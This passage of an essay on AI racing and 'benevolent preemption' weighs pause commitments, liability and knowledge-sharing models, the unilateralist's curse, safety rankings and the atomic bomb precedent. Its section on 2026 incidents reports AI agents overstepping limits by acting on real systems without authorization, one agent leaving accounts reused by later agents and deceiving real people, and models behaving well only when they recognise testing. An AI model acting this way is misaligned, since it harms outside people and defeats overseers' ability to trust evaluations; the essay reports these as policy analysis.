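A company can pause on its own without having to judge what a rival is doing or will do. Suppose company A instead promises to pause if company B does. B then announces that it has postponed its next large training run to improve security, but it continues its smaller experiments. A's managers have to decide whether this counts as a pause, and A's investors would prefer that they decide it does not. The managers also have to guess whether B will stay stopped and how B will interpret their response.

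Irving's plan doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the company still has to decide at some point whether anyone has followed. But by then it has already paused. Under a promise to pause later, if the evidence is unclear, probably nobody pauses.

Developers could reduce the ambiguity by agreeing in advance on what triggers a pause. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a frontier developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses certain work, and the others learn of the failure and pause related work too. They analyse the danger and put precautions in place before anyone resumes. A test result is easier to act on than a guess about a rival's intentions. The scheme still requires developers to report failures that will delay them, and rivals to believe that the failures are real.

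In June 2026, the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argued that Anthropic would never have to keep its promise to slow down if every rival did so, because one of them never would. The post also objected that outsiders could not verify the delay to pretraining that Anthropic announced in November, because they had never seen the original date.

Irving's plan avoids the first objection because the company stops before its rivals do, but the second objection fully applies. A company that defines its own pause can define it loosely, and a rival that cannot verify the pause has little reason to join it. According to UA.News, Amodei has proposed that independent experts work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. They could confirm that a company had stopped the work it said it had stopped, even if the company had defined the pause itself.

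### Racing against one's own interest

The arguments so far ask a careful actor to give something up for everyone's sake. In *Against racing to AGI*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a selfish country should not race either. They define racing as acting mainly in order to speed up one's own AI development and reach AGI before others. They identify four assumptions behind the advice to do so:

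1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not will have a "decisive strategic advantage", enough of a lead to dominate the world.
3. Every country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is already racing or probably will.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung first accept all four, to show that racing would be a mistake even then. They list five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

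- A misaligned AGI takes over.
- The people who control an obedient AGI use it to dominate everyone else.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid change causes one disruption after another until society can no longer recover.
- People gradually hand over power to AI systems that each do as they are told, until human beings no longer control their own institutions.

They argue that racing increases such risks because it trades caution for speed. The five risks rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to address the others. If each had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%.

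This list weakens the case for benevolent preemption because the safety gap mostly affects the first item. A careful developer is less likely to lose control of its system, but being careful does much less to prevent a rival from attacking or to stop society from changing faster than it can adapt. In the same illustration, completely removing the risk of misalignment would lower the total only from 23% to about 19%.

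The second assumption also weakens the case for racing, because if AGI would let its owner dominate the world, every other country has a reason to attack before the owner finishes building it. Later in their paper, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung question whether winning would bring complete domination. If it would not, a preventive war becomes less likely, but winning the race would also be worth much less.

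They then turn to the fourth assumption. In their account, the case for racing treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither country races, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is therefore better whatever the other country does. They warn that only the order of these numbers matters, but the numbers can still illustrate how a shared danger, like the one in Abraham and colleagues' model, can make a country's best choice depend on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose that a race lowers each country's score by 3, whether one or both of them race. A country then does better by 2 if it matches its rival, whether both hold back (3 instead of 1) or both race (−1 instead of −3).

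A country should then race only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to race. If the loss from the danger is 2 instead of 3, it should race when it thinks the chance of its rival racing is above one in three.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that racing might be justified if the opponent were certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible. They also argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, while cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, can make it less likely to do so.

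Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*, using the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. If superintelligence brings decisive military power and states put survival first, a state would see a rival's coming success as a threat to its existence and might go to war to prevent it. Katzke and Futerman add that haste makes the winner more likely to lose control of its system. Even a controlled system would give whoever commanded it enough power to threaten the winner's democracy. A state that wants to survive should therefore prefer that nobody race.

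If the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, better evidence about what the rival is doing could be enough to sustain an agreement not to race. While the agreement lasts, a rival's carelessness also matters much less, because neither side is building the dangerous system.

Both papers are about states. A company cannot deter its competitors the way a state can, but a government could impose the same limits on all the companies in its country. No such authority exists above the United States and China.

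### Making the leader pay

Tan doubts that restraint can survive once a race has begun, so he proposes changing what the racers stand to gain and lose. One of his rules makes the leader liable for unsafe deployment. It can be pictured as a deposit, L, that the leader pays in advance and forfeits if its system turns out to be misaligned. For two equally safe actors, with no share for the loser, the preemption threshold becomes:

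(I + (1 − π)L) / π

The planner's threshold is (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π. The leader's threshold equals the planner's when the deposit L is 2D, because the leader then faces the losses of both actors instead of only its own. With I = 1, D = 10 and π = 0.9, a deposit of 20 raises the leader's threshold from 1.11 to 3.33, so neither actor would deploy before the planner would.

His other rule gives the loser a share of the prize. "Windfall clauses", under which a company promises in advance to give away part of any enormous profit, are one way to do this. The threshold for two equally safe actors is then:

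I / ((1 − 2S)π)

In the example, a share of one third also brings it to 3.33. The loser's share counts twice because the leader gives it up and the follower gains it.

Tan's rules assume that the actors are equally safe, but a benevolent preemptor also has a saviour premium, which was 1 in the example, and the deposit has to offset that too. Because the actor puts its own risk at 10%, it expects to lose the deposit only one time in ten. Offsetting the premium therefore takes another 10 units, which raises the deposit from 20 to 30.

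Overconfidence makes this much worse. An actor that puts its own risk at 1% hardly expects to lose the deposit, so the deposit has to be enormous. A charge on every deployment, whether or not the system proved safe, would depend less on the actor's estimate of its own risk. The table compares the deposit and the charge, with the true risk held at 10%.

| Actor's estimate of its own risk | Its estimate of its rival's risk | Deposit needed | Charge with the same effect |
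|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| 10% | 20% | 30 | 3 |
| 1% | 20% | 420 | 4.2 |

A regulator would have to make its own estimate of the risk to set the charge. That is difficult, but it is better than relying on the estimate of a company that is sure of its own good intentions.

Sharing the prize works even less well on an actor that would race even if there were no prize. With the original gap of ten points, that actor would prefer to follow only if the loser received more than about 53% of the prize, and giving the loser most of the prize would create other problems.

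Nobody could pay the full deposit if D stood for human extinction. Even at $10,000 per life, the loss of eight billion people would come to $80 trillion, about a thousand times what Anthropic raised in November 2026 in what UA.News called the largest share sale in history. Tan acknowledges that nobody could enforce liability after an existential disaster, but still thinks liability would deter unsafe deployment. A misaligned system might cause a smaller disaster that people survived. The leader cannot tell in advance which kind of disaster its system would cause, so the fear of paying for a smaller one should also make the leader more careful about a larger one. This reply depends on the leader doubting its own system, and a benevolent preemptor may not doubt it enough.

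Tan also considers having each side verify the other's research. He expects this to slow the race during development but make it less stable near the end, when one side might break out and finish first. He suggests combining verification with a shared prize, which would make breaking out less rewarding.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also offer its rival knowledge instead of money. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a race in which the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

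In their model, simple payments can fail. If the leader pays all at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it has no reason to keep paying once the laggard can no longer catch up. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race, so the leader still has a reason to keep paying.

The deal also depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. When early advances in AI bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind may agree not to compete. When they bring larger benefits and being first is very valuable, the laggard has to be close enough to threaten the leader, or the leader will not bargain. In some conditions, the gap must be neither too large nor too small.

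Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. A leader that hid its discoveries from the laggard would probably have to keep them out of its products too, and so give up the profit from them. They suggest that in practice the leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular advances on a schedule.

Stafford and Trager compare this with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned that many more countries would soon have the bomb. About 40 became capable of building it, but only nine did. Stafford and Trager attribute this partly to the civilian help and partly to other causes, such as protection by nuclear-armed allies. They also note the worry that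 the help spread weapons technology.

Under this bargain, the leader shares technology it has already tested, and the laggard gives up the dangerous technology. This appeals to a leader that fears its rival's carelessness, because the laggard does not have to repeat the leader's mistakes and reduced competition gives both sides more time to think before they deploy anything risky. But the leader makes no matching commitment, so if it is the more careless of the two, the agreement removes the safer competitor. If the leader is the safer one, the agreement requires it to keep a careless rival close enough behind to restart the race.

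## Are the actors who claim to be safer right about it?

A bargain like Stafford and Trager's makes the world safer only if the leader is more careful than its rival, and the case for hurrying depends on the same condition. Tan's three examples, Amodei, Musk and Altman, cannot all be right that they are safer than the other two, but they need not be lying. Honest, unbiased people would often make the same mistake, because whoever most overestimates their own safety is also the most likely to act on that estimate.

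### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any one of several actors can take a step that affects them all. Every actor wants what is best for the group, and each goes ahead if its own estimate of the step's value is positive. The step therefore happens whenever the most optimistic actor favours it, even if all the others think it a mistake. As a result, harmful steps happen too often, which is the unilateralist's curse.

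Suppose a step is truly worth −1, so nobody should take it. Five actors each estimate its value, and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor takes the step only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that all five refuse is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one of them takes the step 58% of the time.

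In general, if each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly acting, and their errors are independent:

Chance that at least one acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten actors, the chance that at least one takes the step is 82%. Nobody in the example is greedy or biased, and the average of the five estimates is about right. But the actor with the highest estimate determines whether the step is taken, and with five actors the highest estimate averages slightly above zero. Underestimates do almost no harm, because if the step were worth +1 instead, all five would wrongly refuse only about once in 10,000 times.

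Bostrom and colleagues describe a historical case close to benevolent preemption. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium might produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having decided that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Both errors would have made building the bomb look better than it was. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to tell whether his decision to speak up did more harm than good.

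An actor that knows about the curse can correct for it without talking to anyone. Before acting, it asks what the step is probably worth if every other actor has a lower estimate than its own. Careful bidders at auctions do something similar, since the winner is often the person who has overestimated the value most. In one version of the model, the true value is as likely to be positive as negative, and the actors' errors are typically as large as the value. Each of two actors should then act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. If four actors follow this rule and the step is really worth −1, the chance that anyone takes it falls from 50% to about 9%.

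### Judging one's own safety

The same arithmetic applies to companies deciding whether to speed up. Suppose hurrying makes the world safer only if the company doing it is more than five percentage points safer than whoever would otherwise build first. Suppose also that five companies are equally safe, so none of them should hurry. Each estimates how much safer it is than the others, with an error that has a standard deviation of five points. Each company then has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to hurry, and if their errors are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one does. On average, the company with the highest estimate will believe it is about six points safer than the others.

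There may be many more actors than companies, because the actors include everyone who could have started one. In 2015, many people may have worried about Google and had the money or talent to compete with it. The few who started laboratories were probably more confident than the rest that they would do better, and some of that confidence would have been mistaken.

Tan writes that his formula for the preemption threshold formalizes the unilateralist's curse, but his situation differs from the original in several ways. Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it, whereas for Tan's actor, deployment is safer if the actor does it than if its rival does. Two companies could therefore agree completely on how dangerous AI is and still each want to be first, because each thinks it would deploy AI more safely than the other.

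In the original model of the curse, an actor that refrains prevents the harm if everyone else refrains too, whereas Tan's actor expects its rival to deploy anyway. The curse also concerns false beliefs and gets worse as the number of actors grows. Tan's formula includes neither the number of actors nor errors in judgment, so an actor's belief that it is safer lowers the threshold by the same amount whether the belief is true or false.

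The curse applies to Tan's race only in that it selects the most confident actor. If several actors are equally safe and equally worried about catastrophe, the one that most overestimates its own safety sees the largest saviour premium and is willing to deploy soonest. It also gets less warning that it might be wrong than an actor under the original curse, who can notice that four others have considered the same step and declined. In a race, the others are hurrying too, which can look like agreement even though each is trying to beat the rest.

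### Pride and money

The errors considered so far have been random, but people usually err in their own favor when they judge themselves. In a 1981 study, the psychologist Ola Svenson asked groups of Americans and Swedes to compare their driving with that of others in their group. About 88% of the Americans and 77% of the Swedes rated themselves safer than the median driver. Psychologists have since found this "better-than-average effect" for many desirable traits.

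Only half of a group can be safer than its median. Even if everyone in the safer half of the American group claimed to be safer than the median, only 57% of those who made the claim would have been right, which is little better than a coin toss.

Drivers can more easily overrate their own safety because "safe driving" is vague. A slow driver can judge safety by speed, and a fast driver can judge it by reaction time. AI companies can also choose their own measures of safety. One can point to how much it publishes, another to how many outsiders test its models, and each can sincerely conclude that it is ahead on what matters.

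They also have a financial reason to reach that conclusion. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public while competing hard with each other. Employees who own shares become richer if their company keeps going. They would lose, or at least risk, much of that wealth if they decided that a rival was safer and their company should let it win.

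A small bias makes a large difference when the most confident actor decides the outcome. In the example with five equally careful companies, suppose pride and money together raise each company's estimate by 2.5 points, half its typical error. Each company's chance of wrongly hurrying then rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of the five wrongly hurries rises from 58% to 84%.

This makes a company's opinion of its own safety weak evidence, but the opinion may still be correct. Checking it requires comparing companies using evidence they did not choose.

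### How outsiders rank the companies

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026. It also sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven independent experts graded the companies in the areas they knew about, against fixed standards rather than against each other. The institute averaged their grades, with A worth 4.0 and F worth 0.

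| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Governance | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C- | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
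| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- | F |

Anthropic came first overall in the index, which gives its claim some support. The strength of that support depends on which rival would otherwise build advanced AI first. Anthropic scored two grade points above xAI but only 0.38 above OpenAI, a little more than the difference between a C and a C+.

Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI is smallest where it would matter most for benevolent preemption. Anthropic did clearly better on governance and information sharing, but both companies received a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling systems at least as capable as people. OpenAI did slightly better on risk assessment because it ran a wider set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers.

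The index gives much less support to Musk's claim. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and the company fell from fourth to seventh in about six months, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. A company that decided to race in late 2025 because xAI was fairly careful, or because Meta was not, would have had to reconsider by the summer.

There are several reasons not to read the scores as a measurement of the safety gap. The institute relied mostly on what companies disclosed, could not check their claims, and assumed official reports were truthful. It acknowledges that it often cannot tell a company with poor practices from one that keeps its practices secret. This favours companies that publish a lot, such as Anthropic, and hurts the four that ignored the questionnaire, including xAI. The institute also had too little information to judge how well each company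 protects its models from theft, and it says its method may undervalue safety culture.

Some indicators are only loosely related to whether a company's systems are safe. Companies get credit for information sharing by answering the institute's own questionnaire, and also by endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. Even a careful company could not easily sign that statement if it intended to build superintelligence first.

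Nobody knows how to convert a grade on the AI Safety Index into a probability of catastrophe. A gap between two grades might reflect a large difference in safety, or almost none if even the best company's methods would fail on a superintelligent system. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. The highest grade was only a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development.

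### What the 2026 incidents show about relative safety

The institute stopped collecting evidence just before a series of incidents tested the companies' precautions. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached real systems without authorization. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their incidents about a week apart that summer, according to ETV Bharat, and both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two independent testers had found more cases in July, including some in which those two companies' models compromised outside systems.

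These incidents make it hard for any of the four companies to claim that its care was enough. They are much less useful for ranking the companies, because the number of incidents a company reports depends on how many agents it runs, what it asks them to do, how closely it watches them and how open it is about what it finds. A careful company that searches its records and publishes the results could easily look worse than a careless one that does neither.

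A better comparison would give different companies' models the same task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in July 2026, though it was not trying to rank anyone. In a routine test of cyber skills, it ran seven models a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 cases in which an agent went beyond the test and acted on real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

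The 17-to-2 split exaggerates the difference, partly because Mythos 5 had more runs and partly because one run could produce several actions. The AISI counts imply the following.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If the runs were independent and the two models were equally likely to misbehave, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

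But the runs were not independent. AISI found that most of the cases came from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, with a few related actions elsewhere. That agent left behind accounts and other material, which later agents found and reused. If these connected runs count as one episode, very few separate events remain, and the comparison between the models is weak.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. AISI does not say how many of these runs involved each model. It adds that the mistake cannot explain all the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that their actions were real.

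AISI deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safety filters, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, so it was not testing the products that the companies sell. A company with a badly behaved model and excellent filters would look worse in this test than in ordinary use. The five models with clean records may have been better behaved, or they may have lacked the skill or persistence to cause trouble.

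Even so, the result is awkward for Anthropic, and for CA23's view that Anthropic's models behave better than OpenAI's. An Anthropic model misbehaved most persistently in this test, and its misbehaviour included trying to deceive real people without being asked to. The test is too small to show that OpenAI's models are safer, but it doesn't support the claim that Anthropic's are.

### An employee who had worked at both companies

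Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish newspaper article, carried a translation of posts in which Coxon also compared OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon says that many people at OpenAI have not really taken in the risks to civilization. By his account, people at Anthropic understand them well but are racing to build advanced AI first. He says they believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build it themselves despite the danger.

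This recent insider's account of benevolent preemption is more direct than Anthropic's own publications. Coxon accepts part of the company's claim, since he thinks its staff understand the danger better than OpenAI's do, but he denies that this makes its conduct responsible. He thinks anyone who joins the race should be extraordinarily confident that no better course is available, and that a private company should not be making such a gamble.

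According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what would happen as the pressure grew, because a company in a race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He also thought that people used an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster. If he is right that the fear is excessive, they are overrating the danger from rivals, as Rotblat thought he himself had done, and so exaggerating the safety gap.

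His testimony deserves some weight because few people have done the same job at both companies. He also gave up money by resigning before any of his Anthropic shares vested. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, which is not long to judge how it makes decisions about safety. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) said he had spent three years at the lab, but that was his total at both companies.

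Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave the fullest answer. According to Stanciuc, he wrote on X that Coxon was right about the danger and that he himself put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one.

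Hubinger was speaking for himself, and his candour counts in his favour, since the admission could embarrass his employer just before it sold shares. It also shows that in September 2026 Anthropic could not yet honestly claim to know how to build superintelligence safely, though its people might understand the problem better than their rivals and try harder to solve it. If Anthropic is safer than its rivals, it is because it is more likely to find a method in time, and that likelihood is very hard for anyone inside or outside the company to estimate.

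### What would show that a safety gap is real

Some companies may still be safer than others. They differ in what they test, how much they spend on safety and who can stop a release, and some of these differences probably affect the chance of a catastrophe. If two companies are not equally safe and each claims to be the safer one, one of them is right, even if its belief comes partly from the better-than-average effect.

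Bostrom and colleagues also concede that deferring to the majority might have prevented some good things, because dissenters who acted alone have often turned out to be right. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. They suggest that people may remember successful dissenters better than harmful ones. An actor that believes it is safer than everyone else could also be right, but its confidence is poor evidence that it is.

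The actor should therefore discount its estimate more heavily the weaker its evidence is. Suppose a company estimates that it is ten points safer than its main rival. Suppose also that true gaps between companies like these average zero with a standard deviation of five points, and that the errors in the company's estimates have the same standard deviation. The best guess of the real gap is then five points, half the company's estimate. If the company has a 40% chance of winning, the most risk it can justify adding by hurrying falls from four points to two. If outside evidence reduced the typical error to two points and still showed a ten-point gap, the best guess would be 8.6 points.

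Embedded evaluators, the independent experts whom Amodei wants inside AI companies, could supply some of that evidence. They could check much of what the Future of Life Institute had to take on trust, such as whether a company protects its models from theft and whether it follows its own procedures when a deadline is close. They could also find out who can stop a release. The institute criticized OpenAI because its leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the institute could not tell whether anyone at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without senior executives' agreement.

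To show a safety gap, evaluators would have to work in at least two companies, ask the same questions in each, and have no financial ties to any of them. The institute now asks companies about such ties in its questionnaire, because an evaluator who depends on a company for business may hesitate to give it a bad report.

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a specific system is safe enough for a particular use. Publishing one would show how a company reasons about that system, and a good one states its assumptions clearly enough for outsiders to challenge them. If one company's argument survived hostile review and its rival's did not, that would be much better evidence of a gap between them than a difference in how much they publish. From what Hubinger wrote, Anthropic could not yet produce a convincing case for superintelligence, so for now this method could compare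 companies only on weaker systems.

Comparable tests would avoid the problems that make the AISI result hard to interpret. Every model would attempt the same correctly specified tasks, and no agent could leave anything for the next. The testers would run each model with and without its developer's safeguards, and they would decide in advance what counted as misbehaviour. They would also need many more runs. They would need about 750 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that misbehaves 3% of the time from one that misbehaves 6% of the time, at the usual significance level.

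Even a large test might fail if the models behaved well only because they recognized that they were being tested. According to Mint, Coxon told Axios that this had become a routine part of working with advanced AI. Evaluators inside the companies could partly compensate by also examining how the models behave in everyday work.

With evidence like this, actors could decide together instead of leaving the decision to the most confident one. In the example where the step is worth −1, a majority of the five actors would wrongly vote for it about 3% of the time, while at least one would take it alone 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues point to American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The microbiologists kept to the suspension until participants at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975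 agreed on guidelines for continuing.

A joint pause is vulnerable to the opposite form of the curse, because it needs everyone's agreement. If a pause were worth +1 and five companies judged it with the same errors as before, at least one would wrongly refuse 58% of the time. A binding majority vote would also reduce that to about 3%. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that a vote only among those able to take a step may leave out people who stopped developing the means to take it because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among frontier AI companies would leave out people who had decided that the technology was too dangerous to build.

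## How rivals respond to acceleration and to restraint

A company that really is safer than its rivals can still do harm by speeding up if they speed up in response. Suppose the leading company brings its system forward by six months, and its closest rival responds by bringing its own forward by four. The company's lead has grown by two months, but everyone has six months less to prepare. If the rival had also sped up by six months, the company's lead would not have grown.

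The premise that rivals would build the technology anyway leaves out when they would build it. A rival may be certain to build it eventually but still be ten years away, or it may start hurrying only because someone else did. The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of people building a dangerous technology because they feared a rival would have it first.

### The race against a German bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, told the British government that such a bomb might need only a small amount of the right kind of uranium. They reasoned that no shelter would protect people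 from it, so the best defence was to threaten Germany with a similar weapon. They argued that Britain should build one quickly, even if it never meant to attack with it.

Their fear was reasonable. Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists in the world, and its army had a uranium project. But early in 1942 the army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he gave up on the bomb in autumn 1942, after physicists told him not to count on anything for three or four years. Historians still argue whether Heisenberg held back on purpose, but they broadly agree that the German effort stayed small. It never produced a working reactor. The United States began an industrial effort, the Manhattan Project, the same year Germany decided against one, and eventually spent about $2 billion on it.

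By early 1944, British intelligence largely believed that Germany had no large bomb programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted stronger proof and sent a scientific mission to follow the advancing Allied armies. In Strasbourg that November, its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read a German physicist's papers and concluded that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. In his memoir *Alsos*, Goudsmit recalls telling an army officer that the Americans would not need to use their own bomb, and the officer replying that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

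Joseph Rotblat joined the work because he feared a German bomb, and he left Los Alamos at the end of 1944. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he explained that his whole purpose in being there ended once it was evident that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He also recalled that at a dinner in March 1944, Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this 40 years later, but Groves himself testified at a hearing in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge of the project, he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis.

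Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. By his account, the most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and the curious scientists thought the debate about using it could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few agreed with him but stayed because they feared for their careers. He thought most had no scruples about the matter. The project's leaders had been considering targets other than Germany for some time. In May 1943 its supervising committee discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet, partly because the Germans would learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode.

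The Soviet Union responded to the Allied effort. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard account. Spies told Moscow about the British work in 1941. In 1942 the physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. Stalin approved a small project that year, and it remained fairly small until the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later Stalin put Lavrentii Beria, the head of his security police, in charge of a crash programme. Soviet scientists tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949, when the CIA still thought 1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

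The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually, since it had capable physicists and had begun work before anyone knew a bomb would explode. But the American project gave Stalin a design to steal, proof that it worked and a powerful reason to want a bomb. The United States had set out to beat Germany, which was barely competing, and its success brought the Soviet Union into the race.

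### What carries over to AI

The Allies had good reasons to start the Manhattan Project but no plan for what to do if those reasons disappeared. By late 1944 the project had a huge staff, a nearly finished bomb and new reasons to continue. An AI company that hurries because of one particular rival could end up in the same position. It could guard against this by writing down in advance what evidence about that rival would make it slow down.

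Flerov's guess also suggests a limit to secrecy. American physicists stopped publishing so as not to help an enemy, but Flerov inferred from their silence that the work mattered.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. The Allies feared what Hitler would do with a working bomb. Nobody said that the United States had to be first because the Germans would be careless, even though American physicists had worried in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and harm everyone. They concluded from their calculations that it would not.

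AI companies also know much more about one another than the Allies knew about Germany, because they sell their systems to anyone who will pay. They are unlikely to spend years racing a company that has given up, and more likely to react quickly, because each can try a rival's new model on the day it comes out. A company that abandoned AI would also leave a profitable market to others, whereas few people besides governments wanted an atomic bomb. The premise that somebody will build it anyway is therefore stronger for AI than it was for the bomb, at least for systems that people want to buy.

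### How companies react to each other's launches

Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case. Google had demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it as a general chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a month, Grant and Metz reported in *The New York Times* that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved several teams onto AI products. In January Grant described an internal presentation that listed more than 20 planned products. According to the presentation, Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept, and a "green lane" would speed up reviews of whether its products were fair and ethical. Google announced a chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public in March.

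The timing alone would prove little, since Google might have been about to release a chatbot anyway. The presentation is much better evidence, because it shows that the company changed its safety reviews as part of its response. It is good evidence about when Google released products but weaker evidence about when it could build them, because a company cannot train a new frontier model in ten weeks, and Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, which already existed.

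Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was pleased with the effect. That February he told *The Verge* that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

Microsoft had itself been reacting to Google. In a June 2019 email that later became public in an antitrust case, its technology chief, Kevin Scott, told Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about how far ahead Google was in AI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the next month. OpenAI, which Altman and Musk had founded four years earlier as a counterweight to Google, thus gave another very large company a way to compete with Google.

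Rivals can respond to a product before it is launched. In February 2023 Roose reported in *The New York Times* that OpenAI's executives had hurried ChatGPT out partly because they feared that other companies would release chatbots first. Hao and Warzel, writing in *The Atlantic* that November, traced the fear to rumours that Anthropic was working on one. Anthropic did have a chatbot but was holding it back to avoid speeding up the race. If the rumours had the effect these reporters describe, holding it back failed to prevent that, because OpenAI reacted to the chatbot's existence. Both accounts rely on unnamed employees, so they are weaker evidence than Google's presentation.

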